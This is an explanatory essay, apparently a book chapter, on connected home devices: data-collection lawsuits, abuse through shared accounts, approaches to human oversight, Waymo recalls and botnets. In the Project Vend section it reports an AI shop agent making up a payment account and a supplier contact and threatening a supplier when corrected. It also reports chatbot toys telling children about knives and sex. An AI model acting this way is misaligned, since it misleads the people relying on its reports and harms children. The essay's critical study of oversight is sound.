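Texas sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL over this in December 2025. According to Thubron's *Texas sues the 5 biggest Smart TV makers*, the state alleged that a Samsung owner could accept tracking with one click but needed more than 15, across at least four menus, to refuse it. In January 2026 a Texas court ordered Samsung to stop collecting the data, but set the order aside a day later. Samsung settled in February. Fox 7 Austin's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'* (2026) reports that the company may keep using the technology but must first explain it and get owners' consent. Samsung denied breaking the law or spying on anyone.

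The agreement doesn't require Samsung to change anything for customers outside Texas, according to Android Authority's *Samsung TVs will stop hiding the click-through consent screen*. LG reached a similar settlement in May, after which the National Law Review reported that the other three cases were still pending. Private suits have been less successful. Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen wiretapping and privacy claims against Sony, leaving two.

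### Speakers, cameras and cars

The FTC brought two cases against Amazon companies in 2023. In the first, it alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely unless a parent objected, and failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. The recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using the data that people had asked it to delete.

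The other case concerned Ring, which makes doorbells and indoor cameras. The FTC alleged that Ring had let any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. One employee viewed thousands of recordings of female customers over several months, many from bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed. Ring had also used videos to train its algorithms without consent. Its weak security let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers, and some of them used the cameras' speakers to threaten families and shout racist abuse at children. Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete the algorithms it had built from the videos. The FTC later sent 117,044 refunds, averaging about $48 each.

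Data from General Motors cars cost some owners money. GM's Smart Driver feature was supposed to help people assess their own driving. The FTC alleged that GM recorded some drivers' locations every three seconds, along with hard braking, speeding and late-night trips, and sold the information to consumer reporting agencies. Insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover. One customer complained to GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

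Insurers openly offer discounts to drivers who share this information, and some careful drivers would accept. But GM's customers had not clearly agreed to such a scheme, and some did not know they had Smart Driver. The FTC's order, made final in January 2026, bars GM from giving driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For twenty years, GM must also get consent before collecting data from its cars, with exceptions such as emergencies, and let people see and delete the data it holds.

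All four companies settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial. Because the cases came to light through regulators' investigations, they can't show how common such practices are among the thousands of companies that make connected products.

### Advertisements arrive and support ends

In September 2025 Samsung confirmed that a software update would put advertisements on the screens of some of its American fridges. These models cost $1,800 or more, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *Samsung confirms it will begin showing you advertisements*. The advertisements appear in a banner below the weather and the calendar. Samsung calls it a pilot and promised not to base the advertisements on personal data. Owners can turn them off in the settings or choose a display theme that doesn't show them. Shibu (2026) reports in *A Common Kitchen Appliance Is Now Displaying Ads* that one owner told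 the Wall Street Journal he wanted to return his fridge. He objected less to the advertisement than to Samsung adding it after the sale without asking him.

Updates also add features that people want. In September 2026 Samsung began sending this year's AI functions to older fridges and washing machines, some five years old, according to 류 (2026), in *삼성, 5년된 냉장고·세탁기에도 최신 AI 접목*. In the same month a faulty update stopped some Samsung fridges in South Korea from cooling, and Farooqui (2026), in *Update breaks some Samsung smart fridges, resulting in spoiled food*, reported that food spoiled as a result. Remote updates give manufacturers a way to break a fridge after it is sold, a risk that fridges without an internet connection don't have.

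Manufacturers eventually stop updating their devices. In 2016 Nest, by then part of Google's parent company, shut down the servers behind a $300 home controller called Revolv, and the device stopped working. When Google ended support for its oldest Nest thermostats in October 2025, owners could no longer control them by phone, but they could still turn the dial, and the thermostats still ran the heating. They kept working because, unlike the Revolv, they could run their control loop without a server.

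Buyers often cannot find out before they buy how long a device will receive updates. The FTC staff report *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) examined 184 connected products, from hearing aids to lawnmowers. The product pages for 163 of them (89%) did not state how long the maker would supply updates. Staff could not find the answer for 124 products even by searching Google. One page offered "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had ended in 2021.

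The staff gave each search three minutes and did not open manuals or warranties, so a patient buyer would find somewhat more. For 30 of the products with no update period on the main page, the information was elsewhere on the maker's website. But few people read a warranty before buying an ordinary appliance. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, had found much the same when it checked 21 large appliance brands. Only three told customers how long they guaranteed updates.

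Some makers now advertise how long they will support a device. SoyaCincau's *Samsung’s Smart Fridge Now Reads Food Labels With Cloud AI* (2026) reports that Samsung promises up to seven years of support for one of its latest fridges. That is better than giving no commitment, although many people keep a fridge for longer.

### When one person in the house holds the password

People other than the maker can also use a device against somebody. In most smart homes, one person chose the devices, installed them and set up the account. Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied 18 people in shared smart homes and found that the installer had far more say than anyone else over how the devices worked and could also monitor the others through them. In most families this causes only minor conflict, such as arguments about the heating.

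Someone else's control over a device can be frightening in an abusive relationship. In *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who had experienced abuse through smart devices or knew of it secondhand. The interviewees described 39 instances, from hidden location trackers to harassment with smart light bulbs. An abuser who has moved out can still watch through a camera or change the temperature if the account is in his name. A visitor or police officer may mistake the temperature changes for a faulty thermostat, and Stephenson and colleagues found that victims struggled to prove what was happening.

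These interview studies have small samples, so they can't be used to estimate how many households are affected, but they show why ordinary security advice is not enough. A strong password and a code sent to the owner's phone would have kept out many of the hackers who got into Ring accounts, but the abuser may be the person who set the password and receives the code. A list of everyone with access, which any resident could see on the device, would help more. So would a reset button, though using it may alert the abuser and endanger someone who still lives with him.

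### Zuboff's argument

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, offers an explanation for the commercial cases in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She begins with the Aware Home, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2000. Its engineers filled a house with sensors and assumed that the information would belong to its residents. Zuboff asks why the industry that followed assumed the opposite.

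She argues that a company needs some data to provide its service, but its devices produce more than the service requires. She calls the excess "behavioural surplus". The company uses it to predict what people will do, and sells the predictions to businesses that can profit from them, such as advertisers and insurers. These businesses pay more for better predictions, which require more data from more parts of life, so companies have a reason to put sensors into cars, kitchens and bedrooms even when the buyer gains little. Eventually, companies learn that the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it. On this view, the company's real customers are the businesses that buy its predictions, and the person who buys the television is a source of raw material for them.

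Vizio fits this account closely. It lost money on the televisions, made money from what they did after they were sold, and gave its tracking a name that suggested a benefit to the viewer. GM fits the part about insurers.

The car industry also shows where the argument goes too far. In July 2024 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, reported that Honda had sold driving data for about 26 cents a car and Hyundai for about 61 cents. At those prices, the car was clearly the product and the data a small extra. If anything, this makes the practice harder to defend, because a sale worth less than a dollar to the maker could cost a driver far more in insurance.

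The last step has the weakest support. The companies that bought Vizio's viewing data could check whether people visited a website after seeing an advertisement, but some of those people would have visited anyway. Companies try to influence behaviour, as advertisers always have, but the regulators' cases don't establish how much a household's viewing history helps them.

### Three replies to Zuboff

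Defenders of connected products say people get something they value in return. Televisions have become very cheap for what they do, and owners of five-year-old fridges have just received new features at no charge. A buyer who understood the exchange might well accept it. Owners of Vizio televisions could not have understood it in 2014, and Côté's tests suggest that many buyers in 2026 would still struggle to do so. The new consent screens in Texas should provide better evidence, because the share of people who agree to tracking when asked plainly is a fair measure of what the exchange is worth to them.

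Engineers tend to reply that the model can run inside the device. That removes the technical need to send data out, but companies have often moved processing to the cloud instead. Some of Amazon's Echo speakers could turn speech into text themselves, so the recording never left the house. Amazon withdrew that option in March 2025, explaining that its new AI features relied on the cloud. Owners can still ask Amazon not to keep their recordings, but they have to trust the company to delete them, which was the issue in the FTC's case. Samsung's latest fridge also uses cloud AI, to read food labels and keep track of what the family eats.

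Processing data on the device doesn't guarantee privacy either. A television calculates its fingerprints locally and never has to send the picture, but the company still learns what the family watched. Privacy depends on which results leave the house and who receives them.

The remaining reply is that customers can buy from another company, or repair and modify what they own. Cory Doctorow made a version of this argument in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), which says that Zuboff overrates the companies' powers of persuasion and underrates their monopolies. Competition does seem to work for fridges. LG and GE told reporters that they had no plans to show other companies' advertisements on their appliances, so a customer annoyed with Samsung can buy from them instead. Competition works less well for televisions, because all the major makers use content recognition and a set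 without smart features is hard to find. An owner can keep the television offline and plug in a separate streaming box, as Côté suggests, but the company behind the box may then collect much of the same information. Shoppers also cannot choose the maker with the longest support if hardly any makers state how long their support will last.

Efforts to make devices repairable have had mixed results. American state laws on the right to repair mostly require makers to supply parts, tools and manuals, which cannot replace a server that the maker has shut down. In January 2025 the FTC sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that it gave only its own dealers the full version of its repair software. After customers complained that Bose was going to end online services for its SoundTouch speakers, the company postponed the date and published the technical documents that outside programmers needed to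 write replacements.

Google gave the old Nest thermostats no such help, but Cody Kociemba, a programmer, wrote software that restored their remote control. While working on the software in late 2025, he found that unsupported thermostats were still sending readings to Google, including temperature changes and whether anybody was in the room. Google said that these were diagnostic logs not tied to a user's account, and that owners could stop them by disconnecting the thermostat from the Wi-Fi.

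## How devices go wrong when no one is watching them closely

A company that can read a thermostat remotely seldom monitors it, and neither do the people who live with it. Everyone expects the thermostat to run by itself, and it usually does. When it goes wrong, the harm depends largely on how soon somebody notices and whether they can still intervene.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A farmer could supervise a smart pump by approving each action, such as starting the motor, before it happens. Engineers call this being "in the loop". She could instead let the pump run, watch it, and stop it if something looked wrong, which they call being "on the loop". Or she could leave it alone and read the log on Sunday. She would then be outside the loop, able to correct only what happens next.

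Approval is the safest arrangement on paper, because nothing happens until a person agrees. It breaks down when there are many decisions, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a house has 21 devices and each makes 50 decisions a day:

21 × 50 = 1,050 decisions a day

At ten seconds each, approving them all would take nearly three hours. Anyone who tried would soon be pressing "yes" without reading. So the resident checks 20 decisions a day, picked at random, and lets the rest through. If the devices get one decision in a thousand wrong, the house has about one error a day, and the resident finds

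20 × 0.001 = 0.02 errors a day

or one every 50 days. By then about 52 errors will have happened. One error in 1,000 checks is also poor evidence of how reliable the devices are, since it fits a true rate anywhere from about one error in five weeks to nearly six a day.

Most of these errors would be minor, such as a lamp that is too bright. The resident would do better to use the 20 checks on the oven, the front door and the medicine dispenser, but that only works if somebody knows in advance which decisions are dangerous.

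Watching a device avoids the thousand questions, but someone has to watch continuously and have enough time to step in. Reading the log afterwards takes much less effort, but by then a pump may have already burnt out its motor.

### A shopkeeper that was too obliging

A device can follow its instructions and still do harm if they leave something out. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let a version of the language model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* prints part of the instructions, which told Claudius to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat,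 while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

Claudius sold snacks and drinks until an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

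It also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It reported a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist either. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

"Make a profit" was a reasonable but incomplete goal. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to customers' requests. If so, Claudius was in effect also trying to please customers, and nobody had specified how much profit it should give up to do so. Employers rarely write this down for human shop assistants, who usually know not to give away the stock. The invented payment account is a different kind of fault, which better wording of the goal would probably not have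 prevented.

The shop did much better in a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A person had to approve purchases. Weekly losses largely ended. Because so much changed at once, it's unclear how much each change contributed, but Anthropic considers the fixed procedures among the most effective.

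Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, which was less successful. This second agent had to approve financial decisions, partly to stop the discounts, and discounts fell by about 80%. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up the whole price of an item. The boss refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times that number. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

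Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna, which also runs on Claude, received $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. By April 2026 the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush. New shops often lose money at first, so the loss alone is weak evidence that Luna managed the shop badly. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself, until somebody reminded it.

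### Lanes closed for construction

A device with a well-chosen goal can still meet a situation its designers did not prepare it for. Roadworks are common, but each site has its own layout, and one can appear overnight on a road a driverless car has used hundreds of times.

Waymo's driverless taxis began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones beside a closed lane and into an active work area. Waymo told NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. So some of the cars may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway, which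 would make this partly a failure of priorities, as in the shop.

Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled 3,871 cars, which meant sending them new software. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave the zones a higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also let its remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. All the cars had the update by 29 June, and public freeway rides restarted in Phoenix a month later, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

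The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The best-known ones happened on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction zone, and 6 November, when another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo changed its software again on 6 November to keep the cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

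On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it still had no final fix.

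Waymo says none of the autumn's closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. The incidents are consistent with its low rate of injury crashes on city streets, but they show how an average over many millions of miles can hide one situation the cars handle badly. Human drivers stray into roadworks too, and a fair comparison would need the rates for both human drivers and Waymo's cars.

Reviewing incidents afterwards worked up to a point, since Waymo found them, stopped the trips and changed the software. But it twice believed it had fixed the problem, and the incidents continued. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that regulators are also investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and that most of those violations came after the company had announced a remedy. A fix for a rare situation is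 hard to check because the cars may drive for weeks before they meet that situation again.

### A supervisor with nothing to do

Putting a person in the car often helps less than expected, for reasons that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in 1983. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, was mainly about operators in industrial control rooms. She wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate. They also expect the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

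People are bad at watching something that hardly ever changes. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't do it effectively for more than about half an hour. Manual skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched for months may have to take over at the hardest moment with weakened skills. And if the machine decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the operator can't check each decision as it happens.

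An automatic controller may also hide a fault by correcting for it. As a boiler slowly fails, a thermostat can keep the room at 20 degrees by running it for longer. The family notices nothing until the boiler can't keep up, probably in very cold weather. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may require the most spending on training.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 closely matched her account. An Uber test car was driving itself at night, with a safety operator behind the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

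The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking, to protect against false alarms and to give the operator time to act. They had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever their own system was driving.

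Safety therefore depended on the operator, who was looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it treated her distraction as a typical effect of long exposure to automation and also blamed Uber. The company had earlier cut the crew from two people to one, and it seldom checked the recordings from the cameras facing its operators.

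A more attentive operator could well have stopped in time, and telling operators to put their phones away is sensible. But a company that relies on one person to watch an uneventful road for hours, night after night, should expect that person's attention to wander.

### A toy talking to a child

Watching a device closely doesn't help if the person watching can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Some soft toys now on sale contain a microphone and a speaker and send a child's words to a language model. The child is the only person who hears every reply, and a four-year-old can't judge them.

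In November 2025 the American consumer group US PIRG Education Fund published tests of toys with built-in chatbots in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, did worst. It told the testers where to find knives and matches and explained how to light a match. In longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy withdrew the bear and OpenAI cut off the company's access, but the bear was back on sale within weeks. NBC News tested more toys that December, and one explained how to sharpen a knife.

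The testers were adults who deliberately tried to provoke bad replies, and they tried only a few toys, so these results can't show how often a child would hear such things. The effect of a long conversation is more worrying. A language model processes the maker's rules together with everything said so far, and the rules probably have less influence on its replies as the conversation grows. A parent who tests the bear for five minutes would therefore hear safer replies than a child who talks to it for longer.

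Most adults can't judge whether a boiler is running efficiently or whether a pump has given the right dose of insulin, either.

### Letting a language model keep watch

Perhaps a language model can watch a home all day when people can't. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models would notice that something was wrong in a home. It used 2,000 snapshots, each listing the state of 62 devices at one moment, and 2,400 sequences of events that averaged about 400 steps. Half were normal. The others contained problems, such as the heater and the air conditioner running together, the door being unlocked with nobody home, or a tap left on for hours.

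The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of real problems that cause an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best F1 on snapshots was 79.3%, from Gemini 3 Pro, and the best on sequences was 67.6%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because half the cases were normal, a program that flagged every case would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 66.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better on sequences, and in much the same way, flagging 78.2% of the normal ones as well as 91% of the faulty ones. It was also poor at identifying which device was faulty.

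GPT-5 raised the fewest false alarms on snapshots. It wrongly flagged 5.5% of the normal ones and caught 68.9% of the faulty ones, so about 93% of its alarms were real. In a home, where faults are rare, most of its alarms would be false. Suppose GPT-5 checks a house every hour and a real fault is present at one check in 100 days. Over those 2,400 checks, it would raise about 132 false alarms and have a 69% chance of catching the fault, so only about one alarm in 190 would be real. In practice, the false alarms might come in clusters, when one odd but harmless state lasted all day. A family would stop paying attention to the alarms well before a real fault occurred.

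These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Showing them a few worked examples also raised their scores noticeably. Zou and colleagues created the faults by editing normal records, so real faults might be easier or harder to spot. Some of the clearest dangers can be handled without a language model. For example, a cheap leak sensor and a fixed rule can shut off the water.

A more modest task is to refuse commands that a home can't carry out, instead of running some other device, as GPT-4.1 did with the heat pump. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this. A language model first compares the request with a list of what the home contains. It then writes the commands, and ordinary software checks that each room and device exists and that the device can do what the command requires.

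On the HomeBench tests, the system correctly refused 87.04% of impossible single commands, compared with 14.07% for the same small model without these checks. Most of the gain seems to have come from the ordinary software, because refusals fell by only about five percentage points when the researchers removed the language model's preliminary check. However, the system handled only 50.40% of valid single commands correctly, down from 66.96%. On these figures, it gives more right answers overall only if more than about 18% of a household's single commands are impossible, which seems high for people who know what devices they own. It may still be the better choice, since repeating a command is usually less trouble than discovering that the wrong device has been running.

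An agent can also ask when it is unsure, but if it asks too often, the user is back to approving everything. If one bedroom lamp is on and the other is off, "turn on the lamp" clearly means the one that is off. If both are off, the agent should ask which one. Jin and colleagues found that their system completed 71% of the clear tasks without bothering the user, compared with 43% for the older agent SAGE. Both systems asked when they should in 75% of the unclear tasks.

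None of these checks can stop a command that is possible but unsafe, such as heating the oven to 250 degrees when the only person at home is a six-year-old.

### Limits, defaults and delays

A more dependable precaution is to restrict what a device can do, in a part of the system that the model can't change. Claudius couldn't pay for anything by itself, so a person could stop its bad purchases. A thermostat can block any setting above 26 degrees. When Waymo's cars had trouble with floods, the company restricted the weather conditions in which they could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. Officials can impose limits too. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let them clear driverless cars from an area during an emergency. Every limit gives up something useful,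 and Waymo's passengers have lost their faster route.

Designers also have to choose what a device does when it is unsure or loses its connection. For a heating system, the safe default is a low temperature, because switching off completely could let the pipes freeze and burst. Automated insulin pumps generally return to a preset rate if the program stops. A safe default is harder to choose for cars because it depends on the situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping, when stopping would have been safer. But a car that stops in the middle of a freeway creates a new danger. The car therefore has to recognise its situation to choose the right default, and it may already have failed to do that.

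A device's mistake matters less if someone can undo it, which is possible when it switches off a lamp but not when it injects insulin. Designers can make some actions reversible by adding a delay. For example, a fridge that orders groceries could hold each order until the evening so that its owner has time to cancel mistakes. Reviewing orders this way is almost as good as approving each one, and takes far less effort. Delays work only where waiting is harmless, and Uber's one-second delay before braking shows how badly they can turn out when a device needs to act immediately.

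Of the 1,050 decisions made in the house each day, perhaps 15 involve the locks, the oven or medicine. A person could approve all 15 in a few minutes, leave the other 1,035 to limits and safe defaults, and look through the log now and then.

### Loosening oversight by stages

Oversight can also start strict and relax as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The state also limits the system to a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

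The arithmetic gives some support to those numbers. If the system made a mistake with one patient in a hundred, the chance that the first 100 patients would all receive a correct prescription is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so a perfect start would be weak evidence. The chance of 500 correct prescriptions in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The first stage can therefore reveal only fairly frequent errors, and the next 400 patients are needed to detect rarer ones. By that stage a patient may already be using the wrong cream, which is usually a tolerable risk for acne and would not be for heart medicine. The weekly sample has the same weakness as the resident's 20 random checks, and all three stages assume that the physician still reads the hundredth prescription as carefully as the first.

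A count of patients is also an incomplete test, because oversight should tighten again when errors appear. California's ban tightened oversight of Waymo after the company had reopened its freeway service. The count should also restart when a software update substantially changes the model, because a physician who has approved 100 prescriptions from one version has learned much less about the next.

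## How connected devices are attacked and fail together

A software update usually goes to every copy of a device, so a mistake in it can reach them all. Hand pumps can't fail together in this way because nothing connects them.

Suppose a million smart pumps each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping on any given day. If they fail independently, about 1,000 stop each day, and the number is nearly always between 900 and 1,100, so repair firms can plan for it. Now suppose all the pumps depend on one server, which has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. On 999 days out of 1,000 every pump works, but on the remaining day all million stop, and nobody keeps enough repairers or spare water for that. The average is still 1,000 failures a day, so average reliability figures would show no difference between the two designs.

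### Chargers that follow the same price

Devices that share a signal instead of a server can cause trouble even when every one of them works correctly. Power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. If demand jumps, the generators slow down slightly, and if they slow down too much, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers. Suppose electricity gets cheaper at ten in the evening and 100,000 car chargers, each drawing 7 kW, switch on:

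100,000 × 7 kW = 700 MW

That is about the output of a large power station, and it arrives within seconds. The Ontario thermostats that all cooled their houses just before prices rose could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* guard against this by requiring chargers sold for homes and workplaces to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start or change their rate. By default, these chargers also avoid the busiest hours, according to *United Kingdom*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The regulations set those hours at 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays, so without the random delay, the default could cause many chargers to start at once at 10 p.m.

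The table shows how quickly demand rises if the chargers start evenly over the waiting time.

| Chargers | No delay | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 700 MW at once | 70 MW a minute | 23 MW a minute |
| 1,000,000 | 7,000 MW at once | 700 MW a minute | 233 MW a minute |

With a million chargers and a ten-minute delay, demand still rises by a power station's worth every minute. The regulations allow for this by requiring that chargers can wait up to 30 minutes and that the maximum can be changed remotely. The delay doesn't reduce total demand once all the chargers are on, and owners can cancel it at any time. It also doesn't apply to chargers that are responding quickly to support the grid.

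Grids have handled large jumps in demand before. After England lost a penalty shoot-out in the 1990 World Cup semi-final, British electricity demand rose by about 2,800 MW, largely because people put their kettles on. The grid coped because its operators knew roughly when the match would end and had power stations ready. Operators can also plan for chargers that start when the price changes at a fixed hour, but a faulty update that starts the same chargers at an arbitrary moment would be much harder to prepare for.

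### The night the beds overheated

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began to fail in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two copies of a program that kept a database's internet address up to date. One copy had fallen behind and wrote an old record over a newer one. The other then deleted the old record because it was out of date, which left the database without an address. Other services could no longer find the database, and engineers had to correct the record by hand.

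Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted nearly twelve hours more. One reason, similar to the charger problem, was that a control system had to re-register a huge number of servers at once. The queue grew so long that registrations expired before they were complete and had to start again. Engineers got the queue moving by limiting new work and restarting the control machines.

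Eight Sleep sells a mattress cover that heats and cools the bed, for $2,000 or more. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that the outage left some owners with the heat stuck on full and others with the bed stuck in a sitting position. One woman unplugged hers. Another owner complained that one side of the bed had set itself to 110 degrees Fahrenheit (43 Celsius), according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). The covers had buttons for changing the temperature, but Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage* reports that these also needed an internet connection.

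Owners of Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers also reported failures, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025), and Peloton customers couldn't get their exercise classes. The maker of the Litter-Robot, a self-cleaning cat toilet, said that only its app was affected, but Tom's Guide reported that the toilet stopped cleaning itself. Most of this evidence comes from complaints on social media and a website that collects them, so it can't show how many devices failed.

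Within two days Eight Sleep offered an "outage mode" that lets a phone control the bed over Bluetooth. Such a quick repair suggests that the beds had never needed a server in Virginia for basic control. The old Nest thermostats, which kept heating homes after Google ended their remote control, show that the safer design was already well known.

### Hijacked cameras and routers

An attacker can exploit the same kind of dependence. In 2016 a program called Mirai spread through home routers, cameras and video recorders, mostly by trying common factory passwords. Many devices shared the same factory password, so one password opened all of those whose owners had never changed it. The hijacked devices formed a botnet, a group of machines under one controller. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) put its peak at about 600,000 devices.

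The attackers used it for a denial-of-service attack, flooding other computers with so much traffic that they stopped responding. Their target was Sony's PlayStation Network, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, but they also hit Dyn, a company that looked up internet addresses for many websites. Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became unreachable for many people in the United States and Europe. Websites unrelated to Sony failed because they all used Dyn, much as the beds and doorbells failed because they all used Amazon.

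Mirai's successors are much larger. Cloudflare, a company that filters attack traffic for other businesses, estimated that a botnet called Aisuru controlled between 1 and 4 million devices in the autumn of 2025. Its largest attack reached 29.7 terabits a second, roughly thirty times as large as Mirai's biggest. A later attack that year set a record of 31.4 terabits a second, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. A related botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than 2 million devices, most of them cheap Android television boxes.

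If 1 to 4 million devices sent equal shares of the attack traffic, each sent 7 to 30 megabits a second. A few video streams use about as much, so the owner of a hijacked camera might notice only a slow connection. The attack usually harms someone else, so the owner has little reason to spend money on fixing the camera.

ITPro's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* reports that in March 2026 police shut down the control servers of four botnets with more than three million devices between them. Aisuru and Kimwolf were among the four. The effect is hard to judge. By Cloudflare's count, attacks above one terabit a second rose from about 130 in the first quarter of the year to 805 in the second, then fell to 251 in the third. Cloudflare links the fall to the police action, but the number of attacks peaked in the quarter right after it. Attackers had also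 turned to methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers, so the counts are only a rough guide to the number of hijacked devices.

Seizing a control server also leaves the devices as easy to hijack as before. Mirai still made up 92.9% of the distinct malicious programs ten years after it appeared, in a year of blocked traffic studied by the security company Zscaler, according to Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026). Attackers were still looking for a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers.

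### Could hijacked appliances cause a blackout?

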